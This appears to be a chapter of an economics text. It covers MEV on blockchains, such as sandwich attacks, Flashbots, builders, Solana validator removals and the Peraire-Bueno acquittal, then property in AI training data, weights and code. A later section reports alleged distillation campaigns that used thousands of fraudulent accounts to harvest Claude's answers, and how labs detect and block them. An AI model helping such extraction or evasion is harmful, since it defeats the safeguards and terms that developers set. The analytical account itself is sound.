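On many blockchain exchanges, a program takes the place of dealers. It holds a pool of two currencies and trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and 100,000 digital dollars, and the program keeps the product of the two amounts at 100 million. The price starts at 100 dollars a token. A buyer who pays in 10,000 dollars brings the pool to 110,000 dollars, so its tokens must fall to about 909.1, and he receives the other 90.9.

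Now suppose a bot, an automated trader, sees his order waiting and pays a higher fee to go first.

| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 1,000 | |
| Bot spends 5,000 dollars | 105,000 | 952.4 | Bot gets 47.6 tokens |
| Buyer spends 10,000 dollars | 115,000 | 869.6 | Buyer gets 82.8 tokens |
| Bot sells its 47.6 tokens | 109,029 | 917.2 | Bot gets 5,971 dollars |

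The bot makes 971 dollars before fees, and the buyer gets about 8 tokens fewer than he would have otherwise. Traders call this a sandwich attack because the victim's trade sits between the attacker's two.

The bot would take even more if it spent more on its first purchase, so buyers set a minimum number of tokens they will accept. If this buyer refuses anything below 90 tokens, the bot can spend only about 528 dollars ahead of him and makes a profit of about 110 dollars. However, prices also move when no bot interferes, and a very strict minimum makes many trades fail. Some traders have far too little protection. Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, describe one who tried in March 2025 to exchange 220,000 units of one digital dollar for another and received about 5,000.

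### Arbitrage also moves the price back

If no bot interferes, the buyer's trade leaves the pool's price at about 121 dollars, while other exchanges still sell the token for 100. An arbitrageur can buy 90.9 tokens elsewhere for 9,091 dollars and sell them to the pool for 10,000. This earns him 909 dollars and brings the pool's price back to 100.

The arbitrageur's profit also comes from the buyer, who overpaid by making a large trade in a small pool. But the arbitrageur trades after him, so does not worsen his price, and restores the right price for the next customer. Daian and colleagues point out that automated exchanges need constant arbitrage to keep their prices in line with the wider market. The sandwich bot barely corrects the price, leaving it at about 119 dollars. Both kinds of profit count as MEV, so a large MEV total is not by itself evidence of widespread predation. Mancino and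 Sevim cite an estimate that traders made 233.8 million dollars in 19 months from arbitrage between blockchain and conventional exchanges alone.

### Forty-two bids in thirteen seconds

Even useful arbitrage can set off a wasteful race. Daian and colleagues recorded waiting transactions for nine months using six computers around the world. They focused on the simplest opportunities, in which a bot bundles several trades into one transaction and is certain to profit if it goes first.

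In November 2018, somebody offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price, apparently because of a typing error. Selling to this buyer was worth about $267. Two bots competed for the trade by raising the fees they offered, one 42 times and the other 43 times in about 13 seconds. The block that decided the winner included bids made about five seconds in. The winner paid roughly $5 in fees, and the loser paid about $1.50 for its failed attempt. The bots kept bidding for another eight seconds, and by the end the winner's latest offer would have cost it more than it had earned from the trade.

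In the contests described earlier, rivals spend much or all of the prize trying to win it, but over almost 139,000 trades by these bots, the median winner kept 65 per cent of the revenue. One reason is that most opportunities attracted only one bot. Another is that competing bots came to raise their bids by 12.5 per cent at a time, the smallest step that the most common software allowed. Daian and colleagues show that two bots can keep this up without any agreement, provided each responds to a bigger or earlier raise by immediately bidding so high that no profit remains. The money the bots saved through smaller raises would otherwise have gone to the miners as fees.

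Other users still suffered, because failed bids took up space in the blocks and pushed up fees. The people whose mistakes the bots exploited suffered more. Some left public messages under the bots' accounts asking for their money back. One said he was a single parent in a job he hated, though nobody can check whether these stories were true.

### Rewriting the record

Daian and colleagues were more worried about the blockchain itself. Its record is reliable only while block producers earn more by adding to it than by rewriting it. The researchers found one block that contained an arbitrage trade worth 101.6 ether, when the miner's standard reward was 3 ether. A rival miner could try to replace such a block with his own version, in which he made the trade and left enough in fees to tempt other miners to build on it.

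A more ambitious attacker might rewrite a whole day of transactions. Suppose people bought $1 million worth of a token at $1 each, and its price then rose to $3. An attacker who made himself the buyer in all those trades would gain $2 million. In March 2019, renting enough computing power to outpace Ethereum's other miners for a day would have cost about $1.78 million, leaving a profit of about $220,000.

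This was a calculation, not a record of real attacks, and its costs applied to mining, which Ethereum has since abandoned. Ethereum still occasionally discards blocks, usually because they were late. A study of such blocks, described below, found bots profiting from them but could not establish whether anyone had deliberately made a block fail.

### Flashbots and the sealed auction

Several people, including Daian, responded by founding Flashbots, a research and development organisation. In its founding statement, *Frontrunning the MEV Crisis*, Flashbots accepted that somebody would collect MEV and aimed to stop it from becoming "an insiders' game" between miners and a few large traders. Flashbots gave miners free software that ran a sealed-bid auction. Traders submitted transactions privately, with a bid for the place they wanted, so they no longer needed to flood the public network with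 competing offers.

The auction made the bidding more orderly but did not distinguish arbitrage from sandwiches. It also made sandwiches safer for the attacker, who could bid to have his two trades placed immediately before and after the victim's. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) found in *No Place to Hide* that 98.9 per cent of sandwiches against publicly visible Ethereum trades between 2023 and 2026 were profitable before fees.

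Traders now had to trust Flashbots to run the auction honestly and miners not to copy the strategies they could read in the bids. Flashbots admitted that its first version had "incomplete trust guarantees".

### Builders, proposers and relays

After the switch to validators, most of Ethereum adopted a system that divides block production in two. Specialised builders assemble complete blocks and bid to have them chosen. The validator whose turn it is, called the proposer, sees only each bid and a short summary of the block. It commits to a block, usually the one with the highest bid, before the contents become public, so it cannot steal the trades inside. A small validator can therefore earn MEV without trading expertise.

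An intermediary called a relay passes the bids to the proposer and withholds each block's contents until the proposer has committed. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* that a relay could suppress bids, fail to deliver a block, or profit from what it learns, and that Ethereum's protocol cannot detect this. Builders have even more power, because they can read every transaction and add their own.

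The auction also puts honest builders at a disadvantage. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a block has room for three transactions, and the three highest fees are 30, 20 and 15, so an honest builder's block is worth 65. Another waiting transaction pays a fee of only 5 but would yield 50 to anyone who attacked it. A builder who includes it, attacks it and fills the last place with the transaction that pays 30 has a block worth 85, and can outbid the honest builder. Proposers who take the highest bid then reward the attack without seeing it.

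Between late 2023 and early 2024, three builders produced nearly 80 per cent of Ethereum's blocks. A builder with a large market share could do a lot of damage, but it also has more to lose if traders learn that it attacks them and send their orders elsewhere.

### Hiding the order, or selling the place behind it

Traders can also avoid the public pool by sending their orders straight to builders. Heimbach and colleagues report that the share of Ethereum exchange trades that were publicly visible beforehand fell from 60 per cent in mid-2023 to below 20 per cent in mid-2026. Builders can still read these private orders, so traders rely on builders not to attack them.

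Order-flow auctions are meant to return some of the MEV to the user. In the earlier example, an arbitrageur could earn 909 dollars by trading straight after the buyer. The auction's operator might show the buyer's order to several arbitrageurs, accept a bid of 800 dollars for the place behind it, and pass most of that to the buyer. The operator is supposed to reject any bid to trade ahead of the buyer, even the highest. The buyer has to trust the operator to enforce this rule and share the money fairly, and trust the arbitrageurs not to exploit the order elsewhere. Some operators make such leaks less of a risk by hiding part of the order or mixing in decoys. Others show the whole order, but only to approved firms.

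### Chains with a single sequencer

Secondary chains such as Base and Arbitrum process transactions more cheaply outside Ethereum, then record the results on it. A single operator on each chain, called the sequencer, receives everyone's orders privately and decides their sequence. It could sandwich every trade or sell early access to the orders. But like a stationary bandit, it earns fees from all the activity on its chain and would lose income if it drove traders away. It also has to be more careful than a ruler in Congo about exploiting its users, because they can move to another chain in minutes.

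Gogol and colleagues looked for sandwiches on five secondary chains between January and September 2025 and found no sustained or economically meaningful attacks. More than 95 per cent of the trades that looked like sandwiches failed basic economic checks, and the median one lost money. An outsider who cannot see the queue has to guess when a victim will trade, and the researchers estimated that his two trades would land on either side of the victim's only 5 to 20 per cent of the time. To profit at those odds, he needs a victim trading at least 1,500 to 3,000 dollars, but typical trades on these chains were worth 200 to 1,200 dollars. The researchers therefore warn that attacks could return if trades become larger or the queues become visible.

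### Twenty-eight million sandwiches

In September 2026, Heimbach and colleagues published the largest study of these protections, covering six chains from July 2023 to June 2026. They counted only attacks on trades that some arrangement was meant to protect. These were trades that had never entered the public pool on Ethereum, and all trades on the other chains, because the design of those chains was supposed to limit attacks.

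The study looked for apparent sandwiches, in which an account bought a token and soon resold almost the same amount, with somebody else's purchase in between. Ordinary traders sometimes do this by accident, so the study kept only bots that made at least 100 apparent sandwiches, made money before fees on at least 60 per cent of them, and did at least a quarter of their trading this way.

| Chain | Sandwiches | Bots | Profit after fees |
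|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28,042,725 | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $643,000 |
| Ethereum (private trades) | 30,607 | 7 | $255,000 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $2,400 |
| Arbitrum | 0 | 0 | – |
| Monad | 0 | 0 | – |

Solana accounts for more than 99 per cent of the total profit of just over 346 million dollars. Its count depends on the definition of a sandwich bot. The count would fall to 18 million if sandwiches had to make up half of a bot's trading, and rise to almost 35 million if a tenth were enough. The Ethereum count hardly changes under the same tests.

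On Ethereum, private channels seem to have worked fairly well. Bots sandwiched about 1.79 million publicly visible trades in the same three years, almost sixty times as many as private ones, although the large majority of trades were private by the end. All seven bots that specialised in private trades appear to belong to a single operator.

The zero for Monad is weak evidence, because the chain opened only in November 2025. The first sandwich in the Solana data came more than three years after Solana launched. The study's lead author also works for Category Labs, which develops Monad's software, and another author works for Flashbots, which runs one of the order-flow auctions the study examined. The authors have published their code, so other researchers can check the counts.

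The attacks on Base are consistent with Gogol and colleagues' finding. Two of the three bursts, in August 2023 and April 2026, fell outside the months they studied. The third, in February 2025, fell within those months, but Gogol and colleagues searched only within single blocks, and the attacker's trades were always in different blocks from the victim's. That burst earned its operator about 200 dollars, which is hardly economically meaningful.

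### How attackers got past the protections

On Ethereum, no builder's blocks contained clearly more than their share of attacks, although builders were the obvious suspects. The order-flow auctions look more suspicious, since 63 per cent of the victims' trades appear in the records of at least one. In some cases, a trader watching two auctions could have combined what each revealed, and in others, approved firms could see the whole order. The auctions therefore made information available, but this doesn't show that any particular firm misused it. Many of these users also had little to gain from an auction. For 62 per cent of the victims that Heimbach and colleagues could test, no arbitrageur could have made money by trading next, so there was no profit to share.

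An Ethereum block that is broadcast and then discarded also makes its private trades public, and bots carried out 2,576 sandwich attacks on trades exposed this way. The median attack earned 37 dollars after fees when few bots noticed the trade, but only one cent when the trade also reappeared in the public pool and many bots competed for it. This competition passed the money to whoever produced the block and did not help the victims.

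Tron keeps its queue public but processes transactions in the order they reach the block producer. Its founder said this blocked about 98 per cent of attempts to trade ahead of others. Attackers probably succeeded by being faster, much as traders do on stock exchanges. On Base, the first burst of attacks coincided with a known software fault that exposed waiting orders. The February 2025 attacker apparently saw no orders in advance. His main victims were three accounts that made nearly the same trade every two minutes, so he could guess their next trades.

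### Withdrawing money from Solana's validators

Solana has no public pool of pending orders. Users send their orders directly to the next few validators due to produce blocks. But until March 2024, a company called Jito ran a service that let traders see orders headed to participating validators. Jito closed the service, citing harm to users, after sandwich attacks passed 100,000 a day.

A Solana validator's income depends on how many coins other people entrust to it. A few large organisations control a lot of those coins, so they can reduce a validator's income even though nobody can simply expel it from the network. The Solana Foundation removed some validators from its support programme in June 2024 over sandwich attacks. Marinade and JitoSOL, which pool many investors' coins, dropped others in 2025. Heimbach and colleagues tracked what happened after each step. The last column shows how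 many attacks took place while validators with more than one and a half times their expected share of attacks were producing blocks.

| Period | Attacks a day | Under suspect validators |
|---|---|---|
| Jito's service open, to March 2024 | 9,000 | 50% |
| After Jito closed it | 28,000 | 7% |
| After the Solana Foundation's removals, June 2024 | 46,000 | 16% |
| After Marinade's, February 2025 | 26,000 | 9% |
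| After JitoSOL's, October 2025 | 20,000 | 2% |

The removals apparently worked against the validators, who had something to lose, but did much less to stop the attacks. Attackers stopped placing their trades directly around the victim's and spread them over several blocks instead. By the last period, 96 per cent of sandwiches worked this way. The removals may partly explain the fall in attacks since early 2025, but changes in trading volume could also have contributed.

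Most of the remaining victims used a few trading applications. One of them, Axiom, accounted for 41 per cent of victims in the second quarter of 2025, and its share of victims was at least 13 times its share of trading. Counting only sandwiches with a single victim roughly halves this excess. Axiom's customers may have traded more of the obscure tokens that are easiest to attack, so Heimbach and colleagues do not conclude that Axiom leaked their orders. Nearly all of Axiom's sandwiched customers had a protective setting switched on, but it covered only one of the routes by which an order can reach a validator.

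Solana therefore has enforcers but no sovereign. Each enforcer can withdraw its own money or close its own service, but none can fine an attacker, make him compensate his victims, or stop him from opening a new account.

### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

American prosecutors have tried to police this kind of trading through the criminal courts. In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, made about $25 million in twelve seconds at the expense of other people's trading bots. According to the prosecutors, they planned for months to lure the bots into a trap by exploiting a flaw in MEV-Boost, the software through which most Ethereum validators receive builders' blocks. The government charged them in May 2024 with wire fraud and other crimes, in the first federal case of its kind. In 2025 the jury could not agree on a verdict.

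On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers. She ruled that the government had not shown that they made any material misrepresentation, which a fraud conviction requires (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, explains that the false entries they had put in a block's summary had no effect on the relay, and that a bug in the relay itself caused the damage.

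Clarke also noted that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". She said she was not deciding whether the brothers had behaved morally or had broken a law they were not charged under. The acquittal is probably final, because the Supreme Court held in 1977 that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits defendants after a jury has deadlocked. But the acquittal does not make all such conduct legal. A trader who profited from a lie that mattered could still be guilty of fraud, and Congress could write rules for the order of transactions, as it has for other markets.

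### A fair price for an exposed order?

Some people would say that a sandwiched trader has no grounds for complaint. He published his order, or gave it to people who could read it, and chose the worst price he would accept. If he said he would take 90 tokens and got 90, the exchange met his terms. Anyone who dislikes this can trade in smaller amounts, set a stricter minimum or use a conventional exchange. On this view, MEV is a charge for using a market without a gatekeeper, paid by the least careful traders.

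This is a reasonable account of arbitrage, where the trader pays for his own effect on the price and somebody does useful work in return. It is less convincing for sandwich attacks. The buyer agrees to accept a worse price than he expects because honest trades may get in first, not because he is offering the difference to whoever can take it, and the attacker provides nothing in exchange. Many of the victims in Heimbach and colleagues' study had also taken precautions by choosing a private channel or switching on the recommended protection. If exposing oneself to a loss counts as consenting to it, then the owners of the bots that lost $25 million also consented, because they had sent their orders through flawed software.

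### What Ethereum may change

A proposal called EIP-7732 would write the division between builders and proposers into Ethereum's rules. Builders would have to pay what they bid, and proposers would no longer need to trust a relay. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues described it as under debate, and Heimbach and colleagues still listed it as a proposal in September.

The change would protect proposers from builders but would not stop builders from attacking users. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, proposers received 95.4 per cent of the value of each block, and the remaining profits went mostly to a few builders who exploited MEV. Inequality of profits rose from 0.17 to 0.84, on a scale from 0 (everyone earns the same) to 1 (one party earns everything). However, the baseline was a system in which validators build their own blocks. Ethereum already depends on outside builders, so we cannot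 tell from the simulations whether the change would make today's concentration worse.

Researchers have also designed encrypted pools, in which nobody could read an order until its place in the block was fixed, so builders and validators couldn't use its contents to decide where to place it. The wallet or application that handles an order before encryption could still leak it. Users might also lose their rebates, because arbitrageurs couldn't bid for the place behind an order they can't read. Encryption wouldn't help anyone who makes the same trade every two minutes, because others could predict the trade without reading it.

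## Model weights, training data and code: property in things that can be copied

Copying a file, unlike raiding cattle in Congo or Franconia, leaves the owner with the original. Economists call files nonrival goods because one party can use them without leaving less for others. AI companies depend on three kinds: the text, pictures and other data that their models learn from, the code they run, and the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up a finished model. Courts in several countries, and the American and Chinese governments, disagree about when copying them counts as taking.

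### What exclusion pays for and what it wastes

Suppose a database costs 100 to compile and nothing to copy. Twenty firms would pay up to 10 each to use it, and another forty would pay up to 2 each. If the compiler can exclude firms that don't pay but must charge everyone the same price, he earns the most by charging 10, which brings in 200 and leaves a profit of 100. The other forty firms go without, losing 80 of benefit that would have cost nothing to provide. If anyone may copy the database, all sixty firms can use it, but the compiler would lose the 100 he spent compiling it, so he probably never starts.

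Excluding people from a nonrival good nearly always prevents some harmless uses, so it is worth doing only if the good would otherwise be worse or not exist at all. A fence around a field doesn't have this drawback, because a second farmer would ruin the first one's crop. A dictionary probably needs the protection, but a delivery company's record of its own routes does not, since the company would keep the record anyway.

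Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, asked who should own the data that people create by shopping, driving or visiting a doctor. In their model, firms that own such data share too little of it, because a rival who bought it might use it to replace them. If people own their data instead, they sell it to many firms and hold some back for privacy, and the result is close to the best possible. Banning sharing gives a much worse result, because it prevents many firms from using the same data at once.

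Unlike novels, the data in this model are a by-product of ordinary life, so nobody has to be paid to create them. One person's data can also reveal a lot about other people. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showed in *Too Much Data* (2022) that people may then sell too much data for too little money, because a firm that already knows about your neighbours can guess a good deal about you.

Ownership can also block use if too many people share it. Michael Heller's *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998) describes Moscow in the early 1990s, where shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several agencies and organisations held rights over each shop, and any of them could prevent a lease.

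Suppose 100 developers want a collection of texts, and the most each would pay is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A single owner would charge 50, sell to 50 developers and earn 2,500. If nine owners each held a part that every developer needs, and each set a price independently, each would charge 10. The collection would then cost 90, only ten developers would buy it, and the owners would earn 900 between them. They would earn more if one society licensed all nine parts together.

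Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned in 1998 that patents could obstruct medical research in this way. But when John Walsh and colleagues later surveyed academic biomedical researchers, only about 1 per cent reported that a patent had delayed or changed a project. Few respondents regularly checked for patents, so scattered rights may have done little harm partly because researchers ignored them.

### A price for pirated books

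In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The following summer Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongly obtained millions of books from pirate websites. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars, or about 3,000 dollars for each of some 482,000 books. Another judge gave final approval in July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The first payments were expected by 15 November, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, but authors and publishers who disagree about how to divide the money must wait longer.

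American courts can award up to 150,000 dollars a work for deliberate infringement, so the most Anthropic could have owed for these books was about 72 billion dollars. Even 3,000 dollars a book is a strong deterrent, because Alsup allowed the company to buy printed books and scan them. If buying and scanning costs 20 dollars a book, a developer who pirates saves 20 dollars and risks 3,000, which is worthwhile only if the chance of having to pay is below one in 150. But the ruling does little to reward authors for the training itself, because a developer needs to buy only one copy of each book, perhaps second-hand.

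Authors can rarely tell from a finished model whether it was trained on their books. In this case, an American court could make Anthropic disclose its records. Authors would find it much harder to get records from a developer that has no staff or assets in a country whose courts will help them.

### What American courts allow

The main defence in these cases is fair use, which allows some copying without the copyright holder's permission. Judges consider, among other things, what the copier used the work for and whether the result harms the market for the original.

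Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in California, ruled for Meta, but mainly because the authors suing it offered too little evidence of harm. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the ones it was trained on. Alsup had compared this worry to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write will produce too many competing books.

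In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had built a search engine for legal research to compete with Westlaw. Westlaw's editors summarise points of law in short headnotes, and ROSS's contractors used thousands of these to frame the questions in about 25,000 training memos. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, concluded that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair, because ROSS aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for a very similar purpose.

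Madigan (2026), writing for a rightsholders' group in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues that the ruling should worry companies that make chatbots. It does weaken any claim that training is always fair use. However, ROSS's system only returned passages from court opinions, so a company whose chatbot writes new text can still argue that its use is more transformative. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision for protecting headnotes that so closely follow the law they summarise.

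The largest pending case combines suits by the New York Times, other publishers and book authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies argue that their models learn from the works instead of reproducing them, while the publishers object to unlicensed copying that produces competing products. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) counts 56 briefs from outsiders. OpenAI quotes the American government's brief, among others, in its favour, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

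OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If that search was sound, users rarely receive copied articles. The publishers' complaint about competition would remain, because a reader who gets a good summary may have no reason to visit the newspaper.

By 24 November the two sides in the authors' case had finished their written arguments and were waiting for a hearing date (Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026)). The law professor Matthew Sag expects the ruling to be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims (*My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*). The losing side will probably appeal.

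### Munich and London

In November 2025, two European courts disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In Munich, GEMA, the society that licenses music for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights and that this was itself a form of copying. European law allows some copying for data analysis, but the court decided that this exception did not cover a model that had memorised a work. It held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs. The judgment could still be appealed.

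A week earlier the High Court in London had ruled on a claim by Getty Images, a picture agency, against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claim during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that supplying the model in Britain amounted to importing an infringing copy. The judge rejected this argument because the model's weights did not store any of Getty's pictures. She did find that some generated images had infringed Getty's trade marks by imitating its watermarks. She later let Getty appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

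The two courts may have ruled differently partly because the Munich court had seen the model reproduce the lyrics. But the London case shows how a developer can avoid liability by training in one country and selling in another. The European Union tried to prevent this in its AI Act. Since August 2025, anyone offering a new general-purpose model there has needed a policy for complying with European copyright law, and the Act's preamble extends this requirement to models trained elsewhere. The EU can fine the supplier or keep the model off its market, but it cannot stop training done abroad.

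### Charging crawlers at the gate

A publisher can also control access to its website without relying on copyright. Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should not visit, but a crawler's operator can ignore the file.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. It also launched a trial of Pay Per Crawl, which lets publishers set a price per page. A crawler that requests a page without offering to pay receives the price instead of the text, and Cloudflare collects the payments.

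Publishers had let search engines crawl their sites for free because search engines sent them readers. According to Cloudflare's figures for June 2025, Google collected about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, OpenAI about 1,700 and Anthropic more than 70,000.

Cloudflare can detect a crawler by comparing its behaviour across many sites and can block it immediately, wherever its operator is based, so it can act much faster than a court. But it cannot punish anyone for pages already copied, and operators can disguise their crawlers as ordinary readers. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the search company Perplexity of doing this, which Perplexity disputed. At that time publishers also found it difficult to charge Google, because the crawler that supplied its AI answers also listed their sites in its search results.

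### Secret weights and published ones

Most leading American laboratories keep their weights secret and let customers use the models only through the laboratories' own servers or approved cloud services. Trade secret law protects the weights if the owner takes reasonable precautions, but the authorities can punish a thief only if they can reach him. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China. American prosecutors could try him because he was in California.

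Copyright may not protect model weights at all. American law requires a human author, and although engineers choose a model's design and training data, an automatic process sets its weights. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers. Meta sent copyright notices to have a download tool removed, but copies of the weights kept spreading.

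Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can run, study or adapt a published model, and its developer cannot withdraw it. The developer may still gain by selling related services, using other people's improvements, or weakening rivals who sell access. A licence can set conditions, but if nobody owns the weights, it may bind only people who have agreed to it.

### Training on another model's answers

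A competitor can also learn from a secret model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends one model many questions and trains another on the answers. Distillation can be effective with fairly little data. In early 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek greatly improved several small models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own larger model R1.

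In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate in general, and laboratories often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objected to the deception and the breach of its terms of service. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

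The accusations grew during the year. Anthropic's later figures, from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), cover periods of different lengths, so daily averages are easier to compare.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1,640,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
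| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to build Kimi K3. He did not explain how the government knew (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Fable had only recently come out, so its answers could probably have influenced only the later stages of K3's training. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

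In a joint advisory the same month, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. Some details are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after both the stated period and the release of the original R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

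China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound". Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese company's research institute, told the state-owned Global Times that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Most of the published evidence about particular campaigns comes from the accusers. But Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. There is therefore good evidence that the practice occurs, but it doesn't establish how much of China's progress is due to it.

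### Who can stop distillation

The laboratories detect distillation themselves, by looking for accounts that share payment methods or send thousands of similar questions. They can close the accounts, exchange information with one another and change what the model reveals. Anthropic reported in October that, in early results, new safeguards reduced the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent. It also acknowledged that the safeguards inconvenienced honest customers, since some developers had to update their software and the filters could block harmless requests in up to 0.1 per cent of cases.

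These measures don't help when a developer buys conversations that other people have already had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this route as elusive. The buyer may never have agreed to the laboratory's terms. The laboratory also can't easily claim to own the text, because American copyright does not cover purely machine-made writing, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms assign to the customer whatever rights the company has in the answers, while forbidding the customer to train competing models on them.

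Trade secret law may offer the laboratories more. It generally allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, but it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain one. In 2020 an American appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could amount to stealing the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A laboratory could make a similar argument about false accounts, but it would still have to collect damages from a company in China.

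The American government can restrict exports to a company anywhere by adding it to a blacklist called the Entity List. By mid-October it had not blacklisted any company over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass a bill against model theft. A separate bill, introduced in October, would have a federal agency write guidance on defending against distillation. One of its sponsors told Johnson (2026), for *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that distillation encourages stealing over innovation.

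The effect of distillation depends on how much income the copied laboratory loses. Suppose a model costs 100 to develop and would earn 160 if nobody distilled it. If a cheap imitation reduces that to 120, the laboratory still develops the model and customers benefit from lower prices. If the imitation reduces it to 90, the laboratory does not develop the model, and there is nothing to distill. In a letter to American lawmakers that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic wrote that distillation turned "hundreds of billions of dollars" of American investment into a subsidy for competitors. Investment on that scale suggests that distillation has not yet made investing unprofitable, although companies might have invested more without it.

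A laboratory that refuses to distil can fall behind laboratories that distil. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned the practice in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023*).

### One rule for books and another for answers?

Critics see a double standard in the American laboratories' position. If training OpenAI's models on newspaper articles without permission is fair because the models only learn from them, it is hard to see why training a Chinese model on Claude's answers without permission is theft. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's accusations alongside the settlement Anthropic had reached with the authors five months earlier.

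The laboratories' best reply is that they object to how the distillers got the answers. The distillers allegedly lied about who they were and broke terms they had accepted, whereas much of the web was open to any reader. This difference is real, but it does not hold for everything the laboratories have done. Anthropic took books from pirate sites, and many publishers' terms forbid training on their articles.

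The laboratories can also point out that a distilled model is a direct substitute for the original, while a chatbot is not a substitute for a novel. The ROSS decision supports giving weight to this distinction. However, news publishers say the laboratories are themselves selling a substitute when their chatbots answer readers' questions from the publishers' reporting.

Anthropic's other main argument is that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using a model to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. If so, governments may have good reason to act. But this argument is about safety, not ownership, and it would apply equally to a dangerous model that somebody had trained without copying anyone.

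A laboratory can hold both positions consistently if it accepts that anyone may learn from material obtained honestly, but no one may obtain it by deception or use it to build a direct substitute. Under this rule, the alleged distillation would be wrong, and so would Anthropic's use of pirate libraries and disguising a crawler to get past a publisher's block. The laboratories would also have to prove, case by case, that their products do not replace the works they learned from.

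### Code that has to stay open

Many programmers use copyright to keep their work free. Under the GNU General Public License, which Richard Stallman first published in 1989, anyone may use, change and pass on a program. But anyone who distributes a modified version must offer its source code, the form that programmers can read and edit, on the same terms. This requirement is called copyleft. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, let a company improve the code and keep the improvements secret, usually on condition that it credits the authors.

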